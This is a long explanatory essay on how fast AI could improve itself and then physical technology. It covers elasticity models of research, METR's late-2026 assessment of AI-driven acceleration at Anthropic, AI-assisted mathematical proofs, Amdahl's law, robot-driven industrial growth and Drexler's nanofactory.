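In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that need the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, AIs restricted to small experiments would keep finding the less valuable improvements.

A reader of the note's Alignment Forum version objected to the production function. The reader imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee. People there could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would barely improve on Bob's pace. They would be wrong to assume that labour and compute were in balance at the start. Davidson accepted most of this. The ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude,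 so if the elasticity were low, one of them should already have become a hard limit, and neither has. He concluded that σ in the simple model should be above 0.83, but thought the objection was weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is between 0.83 and 1, compute limits the later stages of an explosion much more than the early ones. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. A hundred-thousandfold increase speeds it up 20-fold at 0.83 and 316-fold at 1. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year. A less extreme speed-up is more likely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 per cent chance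 that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces more than ten.

In *Economics of recursive self-improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) examined possible bottlenecks, including experiments, training compute and the compute that runs AI models. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, though this eventually requires a training run at the frontier, which very few organisations can afford.

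### Chips to run the researchers

AI systems that do research need inference compute, which is the compute used to run a trained model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think spending on inference was probably still small compared with wages and experiments.

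*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of compute. Standard models treat research labour as one quantity, but Tadepalli divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

With fixed computing power, AI self-improvement can keep accelerating only if the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all without running any more AI researchers.

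To estimate returns for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, and attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, which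 means that each doubling of research effort increases the maximum that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour about 11-fold.

The 95 per cent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either could be below 1, which is too low for an explosion. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of them, so it is more likely to be the limit. It is also the less certain input, because Tadepalli combines four estimates of its growth that range from 0.09 to 1.17 log units a year.

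The 3.45 figure depends heavily on an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, borrowed from a model of AI and the economy. With an elasticity of zero, the figure would be about 1.35. A more serious limitation, which Tadepalli states, is that the model contains no experiments. The 49 per cent figure therefore leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Counting compute for experiments among the research inputs would raise the growth rate of those inputs to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8.

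### Adding chips to the loop

AI could also help increase computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops to the one in software. AI designs better chips in the chip technology loop and helps make more of them in the chip production loop.

Compute does not hold back research if it grows as fast as labour. If both grow 1,000-fold, the production function gives 1,000 times as much research, whatever the value of the elasticity σ.

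The condition for acceleration also becomes easier to meet, because the effects of better software and better chips multiply. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they produce 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition for a company or economy that spends its income from AI on more compute and data. The strengths of the software loop and the loops running through income must add up to more than 1, so a software loop of 0.7 would be enough if the others added 0.4.

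Each round of self-improvement takes longer if it depends on new hardware. A company can copy better software onto its existing machines within hours, but a better chip must be designed, tested and manufactured before it can replace any old ones. Making and running many more chips requires building factories, the machines inside them and the power supply for the data centres. If a new factory takes three years to build, each round of a loop that depends on new factories takes at least three years, however fast the AI is.

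Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A takeoff lasting weeks would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips that already exist. Over several years, compute is unlikely to stay fixed, even without help from AI. Even if thinking couldn't replace compute at all, the maximum pace of research would double every seven months for as long as that growth continued.

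## How fast AI was improving AI at the end of 2026

Most of the quantities that determine whether AI research speeds itself up are known only inside a few companies. One of them, Anthropic, gave access to METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there, who studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

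METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How METR measured the pace

A single benchmark doesn't measure several years of progress well, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which it also uses to score models it hasn't released.

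METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, scores rise as much in a year as they would have in about 23 months at the earlier rate.

The unreleased models make a difference to this result. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating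 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which cuts the extra progress in a year from about eleven months' worth to about five. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

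METR also lists reasons to think that the baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, was unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. METR warns too that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But 1.9 could instead be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

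AI progress had sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Around that time, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. A new way of training models can therefore nearly double the pace without AI doing the research, so METR had to work out what caused the new acceleration before it could draw conclusions about self-improvement.

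### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so extra chips for training can't explain the acceleration. The remaining explanations are better ideas, more or better staff, and AI's help with the research. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

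If the 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI sped up its progress by a factor of about 1.6. That is a large effect, but smaller than the "twice as fast" in the headlines.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, in return for giving METR access, had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the attribution are among the redactions. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.) Even with the full evidence, METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far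 more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

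There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also seems to have changed its mind, since the team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sceptics persuaded by confidential data are more credible than people who expected the result, though they can still misread ambiguous data.

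Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's for months. The company's public risk report of August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. A less definite private version, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

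Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. It counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

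### Why staff reported a twelvefold speed-up

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. The meaning of "12 times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict meaning, in which AI helps as much as if employees did everything that many times faster, including meetings and thinking. Someone who now makes a dozen charts in the time one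 used to take might answer "12" even if only two of the charts were worth having.

METR (2025) also has experimental evidence that people misjudge this. In its trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 20 per cent. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than Anthropic's in late 2026, so the 19 per cent figure is no guide to the current speed-up, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust a Slack poll.

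METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, again deciding at random which tasks allowed AI. METR (2026) reported that wider adoption of AI had made its effect on individual tasks harder to measure.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him.

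Cotra argues in three steps that a large speed-up for individual researchers would still be compatible with only a doubling for the company, and may even be necessary for it.

1. A model's overall ability depends on both its training compute and its software. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Suppose that each used to supply half the growth. Software progress then has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
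2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, research grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase between four- and ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI's contribution has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace, so after several months the required increase may be about tenfold.

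Cotra notes that ten is close to 12, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because she says the right figure could be substantially higher or lower and her second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments. With the low elasticity of 0.5 from the previous section, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software research, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, compute seems less likely to limit research so tightly.

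### OpenAI's classification

OpenAI made a related judgement about its own model in November 2026, when it classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of the framework defines a High model as one that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.

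The level above, Critical, is much closer to an intelligence explosion. It requires either an AI that does research better than human scientists or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A company could reach High without its progress speeding up much, for instance if its researchers had plenty of engineering help but too few chips to test their ideas. The classification fits METR's picture of AI as a powerful assistant, but it isn't a second measurement of the pace.

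### Can the loop sustain itself?

Several pieces of evidence from before METR's report suggest that AI was still a long way from running the research alone.

The most direct test is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

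Two papers are a very small sample, and the test did not include Anthropic's newest internal models, but METR's findings do not contradict its results. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. An agent that does all the engineering and then draws a poor conclusion is a great help to a researcher who can spot the mistake, but it can't yet replace that researcher, as the strongest versions of the loop require.

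Cunningham and colleagues had published their condition for self-sustaining growth in the same month. The condition depends on the strength of the feedback, so a large one-off gain from AI doesn't satisfy it. METR's report doesn't change the condition or provide the number still needed to test it. But METR saw no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this either, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more details arrived.

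The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. He did not have the data on Anthropic's unreleased models, the main evidence that progress had sped up. A larger effect from AI would shrink the gap he described, but it isn't possible to say by how much, because the speed-up of 1.9 measures the rate of progress, while Naam's multiple refers to how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. METR did not refute his conclusion, but it needs updating.

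Experts are also divided. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority of those asked gave at least roughly even odds to a version of the intelligence explosion argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Many others thought it unlikely. The researchers answered before AI was doing much of the research at any company, so their answers mostly reflect how convincing they found the argument.

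In September 2026, a group warned that the pace of AI progress could become uncontrollable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark work at companies that can see their own unreleased models, so their knowledge is more recent and their concern carries some weight. But the warning is a judgement about where the trend may lead, not another measurement of it.

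### A faster pace and a growing one

Cotra's third step shows how a self-sustaining loop would differ from a temporary speed-up. Suppose AI now multiplies research labour by 10, and progress runs at twice its old pace. Because ideas are getting harder to find, AI will have to multiply labour by 20 next year to keep up that pace. If better models raise the multiplier only to 15, progress slows even though AI has become 50% more useful. If they raise it to 40, progress speeds up, and the resulting models may raise the multiplier further.

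Both futures are consistent with the doubling that METR measured. To tell them apart, we need to know how the multiplier changes from one generation of models to the next. The best public hint is that staff reports of it rose from about 6 to about 12 within months, but these come from Slack polls that METR considers very weak evidence. Another year of AECI scores would help more. If the pace rose from 2 to 3 or 4 without faster growth in compute, it would be hard to explain the rise as a one-off gain from better tools.

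Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. If AI progress instead held steady at twice its previous pace, ten years of progress would take five, which would be important but not a hard takeoff.

METR also did not measure progress in any other field. AECI scores rise when models get better at well-specified tasks, whether or not new medicines reach patients any sooner. A forecast about medicine needs separate evidence on how quickly better software leads to working treatments.

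## How fast better software becomes better physical technology

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, physical technology might speed up only years later, or never.

Cotra suggests measuring the physical acceleration directly. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she takes as a baseline the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields from 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring.

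On the fast view, automated AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI can then create things in months, weeks or days that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. On the slow view, the feedback loop still accelerates, but only after machines can also do the physical work behind AI, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about an AI catastrophe hold a third view, that automated science makes research modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down.

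People who hold these views can agree on when AI will match human scientists, but they disagree about how much a scientist's progress depends on thinking and how much on waiting for physical processes.

### Learning more from less data

The fast view assumes that an AI would need very few experiments. The argument is that people choose many experiments badly and miss much of what they could learn from existing data, so a far better thinker could learn the same things from far fewer experiments.

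Suppose there are a million possible explanations for something and exactly one is right. Testing them one by one takes about half a million experiments on average. If a researcher can design each experiment so that half the remaining explanations predict one result and half predict another, 20 experiments are enough. The researcher can also plan all 20 in advance, by numbering the explanations in binary and using each experiment to find one digit, and then run them at the same time. If each experiment takes a month, the search takes one month, compared with about 40,000 years for testing the explanations one by one.

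Real science sometimes works a little like this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that Einstein relied on mathematics, thought experiments and years of concentration, as well as data, to arrive at general relativity. His theory explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859, so a better thinker might have found the theory decades earlier. But physicists still had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test whether the sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted.

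AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more recent example. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to do what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Its predictions also leave out details that matter for drugs, including some about how other molecules attach to a protein.

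Some questions need a minimum amount of data, however clever the person asking. If a component fails once in every 1,000 uses, an engineer has to test it about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. An engineer who understood the material well enough could calculate the failure rate instead, but that understanding would also rest on measurements. The 20-experiment example generously assumes that the right explanation is on the list, that the results contain no errors, and that somebody can build an experiment that splits the list in half.

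So greater intelligence could eliminate a great many wasted trials, but it can't extract information that the data doesn't contain.

### What needs a laboratory

Progress can be extremely fast in mathematics and much of computer science, where researchers need only thought and computation, but computation takes time too. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used Claude to adapt decades-old software for factoring large numbers. The program still had to run for ten days on up to 2,048 graphics chips to factor a 270-digit number.

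Simulation can replace experiments where scientists know the relevant laws and computers can handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help in fields including biochemistry, materials science and robotics. Chemistry follows the known laws of quantum mechanics, but an exact description of just 300 particles with two possible states each can require 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and measure real molecules to find out where the approximations fail. Better software would reduce the need for these measurements.

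Researchers have to take measurements when they don't know the laws or the starting conditions well enough to predict the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in high-energy particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A drug, for example, acts in a body whose interactions no one has fully described.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far of what AI can do when it doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

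A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, including Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Several proof checkers then accepted the result. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single check because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

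The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account by December, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the proof.

The November proof raises the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis to 100 per cent. Claude's previous best result, which Anthropic reported in August, had raised it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Two of the company's own mathematicians validated the August paper.

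Outsiders have confirmed other results too. In July, AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. The result had passed verification by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In October, OpenAI released a proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers. The proof lowered the best known exponent of n from about 2.37 to 2.25. Independent mathematicians have since written up and extended the argument, according to Bauschard.

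The evidence for some other claims is much thinner. Google posted six papers by a team of AI agents in one day, and Bauschard wrote in late November that no outside expert had checked any of them. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* was more cautious, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not read the paper when he commented on it. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra solved or substantially advanced several decades-old problems, but Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports this as the company's claim and cites no outside check.

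Checking is becoming a larger part of the work even in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one researcher held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. But a computer can check a formal proof using only the proof itself, whereas testing a design for a battery that should last 20 years requires somebody to make the material, build the cells and charge them thousands of times, even if an AI produced the design in a minute.

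A correct theorem may also be far from a useful product. Google's papers include a claimed advance in factoring large numbers, but the method would be far too slow on numbers of realistic size to threaten encryption. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up thinking, but they provide very little evidence about how long the rest of developing a technology takes.

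### When thinking is no longer the slow part

The effect of faster thinking depends on how much of a project is thinking. If a share f of the project's time goes into thinking, and AI does the thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project has eight years of thinking and two years of building and testing, then f = 0.8, and thinking ten times as fast cuts the project to 2.8 years. Even instant thinking would cut it only to two years, a fivefold speedup.

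This calculation assumes that the two physical years stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that when thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments. Some of the originally planned experiments would be unnecessary, and others could run at the same time. If better planning halves the physical time, the ten-year project takes one year, which is a tenfold speed-up. If it cuts the physical time by nine-tenths, the speed-up is 50-fold.

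This is a good reply, but running 20 experiments at once takes up to 20 sets of equipment, so laboratories become scarce instead of time. Some steps also have no obvious shortcut. If engineers have to watch a material age for six months, the project can't take less than six months, however many laboratories they have.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the progress of the century after 1925 had come that quickly, the first atomic bomb test would have taken place about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

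Their argument starts with how fast research capacity is growing. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote in March 2025, AI's research capacity was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability took a tenth as much computing power each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Once AIs do as much research as people do, total research grows at roughly the same rate as AI's capacity.

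They then calculate how much research a century in a decade would take, using a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find.

1. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
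2. The easy ideas then run out ten times faster, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up the pace. Over a decade, that is a factor of 29.
3. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 620.

In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no intelligence explosion in software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. By their formula, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

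They also test what happens if physical labour and equipment account for 30 per cent of research and don't grow. The formula then requires about 7,000 times as much thinking, and they allow for 10,000. A ten-million-fold increase is still far more than enough.

This result is much more optimistic than Amdahl's law because the two formulas use different elasticities of substitution between thinking and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of 1. With a 70 per cent share for thinking, a thousandfold increase in thinking produces about 126 times as much research. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, and the same increase produces only 3.3 times as much. Nobody has data from a world with ten million times as much thinking per laboratory, so the choice between these formulas is largely a judgement.

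A footnote in the paper gives a less favourable model, in which research speeds up only with the logarithm of effort. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase is just enough for tenfold progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is then no longer clear.

They also argue that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even if medicine didn't advance, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could amount to a century's worth of progress overall. That may be true of technology as a whole, but a 40-year-old can't use it to predict future treatments.

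A century of progress in a decade is also far slower than Cotra's fast view, in which two centuries of progress would take two months. That would be a 1,200-fold speed-up, so the ten-year project would have to finish in three days, including all its building and testing.

### Robots that build robots

If a shortage of laboratories and factories holds technology back, the pace of progress depends partly on how quickly AI could build more of them. Today, extra machines need extra people to operate them. If robots could do nearly all physical work, they could also build more robots, along with the factories, power plants and chips that robots need.

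In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software. The software loop is limited to the chips available, whereas the industrial loop makes its own. Twice as many automated factories can produce twice as much, and better factory designs increase output further.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* starts from the robots companies make now and assumes that people still run the factories.

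| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated factories (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | About 2.5 years | An assumed two years for factories to build their equals, with three-quarters of them doing so |
| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year | Data on US industry |
| Yearly production of humanoid robots (Epoch AI) | 6 months | Estimated production of about 16,000 in 2025 |
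| Robots paid for by their own earnings (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Less than 6 months | Today's robot prices and wages |
| Industry at its fastest (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Days or weeks | Fruit flies, which can double their total mass in under a week |

The factory estimate is the easiest to defend, because high-tech factories and power plants now take one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. But if a mine or chip factory that supplies a necessary input takes four years, the rest of the industry may have to wait for it.

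The estimate for self-financing robots assumes that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as a person on $50,000 a year, so it earns $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. Those earnings depend on human labour staying scarce. If competition between robots cut the value of their work to a fifth, each would make only $25,000 a year after running costs and take four years to pay for itself. Cheaper robots would offset some of that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total installed capacity.

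Epoch AI's six-month doubling time is for a young industry growing from almost nothing. Reaching a billion humanoid robots a year would take about 16 more doublings, or eight years at the same pace, but few young industries keep up their early growth for that long.

Fruit flies show that physics allows complex machines to copy themselves within days, but engineers may not be able to build such machines from steel and silicon. Flies also have an easier task because they find their food ready-made.

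Earlier jumps in growth offer a rough comparison. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says that humanity's doubling time fell from a quarter of a million years among foragers to a thousand years among farmers and about fifteen years in the industrial era. Another reduction of similar size would bring it to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, but they make it hard to dismiss a large jump merely because growth has been steady for a lifetime.

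Automated industry would also start small. If it began at a thousandth of world output, it would need ten doublings to match today's economy. That would take 25 years at the factory estimate's pace, ten years at Binder's, and ten weeks with weekly doublings. Weekly doublings couldn't last long on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put humanity's energy production at about 0.01 per cent of the solar energy reaching the planet, which leaves room for about 13 doublings, or three months of weekly ones, if energy use grows with output.

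Annual doublings would be enough for something like Cotra's slow view. Her fast view requires machines that can make entirely new things within days or weeks. The best-known proposal for such machines is molecular nanotechnology.

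## Why the fastest scenarios lean on molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes things by placing molecules one at a time, but the proposal is decades old and fairly detailed.

### Drexler's nanofactory

The idea of molecular nanotechnology goes back to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He imagined a series of factories, each building smaller ones, until the smallest could make products with atomic precision. K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in position. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) recalls that the book's promises included something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system. Drexler also warned that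 assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that fits on a desk. Its smallest devices join molecules by pressing them together in the right position, which he calls mechanosynthesis. Conveyors carry the resulting parts to larger devices, which join them into larger parts, and so on up to products a person could hold. One of those products could be another nanofactory. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to develop a nanofactory supplied with electricity, cooling and simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas.

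In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide. Holding them in position would prevent most unwanted collisions. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

His case for high productivity rests on a scaling law:

1. A robot arm one metre long, moving at one metre per second, takes a second to travel its own length.
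2. An arm a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, takes a millionth of a second.
3. If each arm carries a load in proportion to its own weight, a kilogram of the small arms moves a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones.

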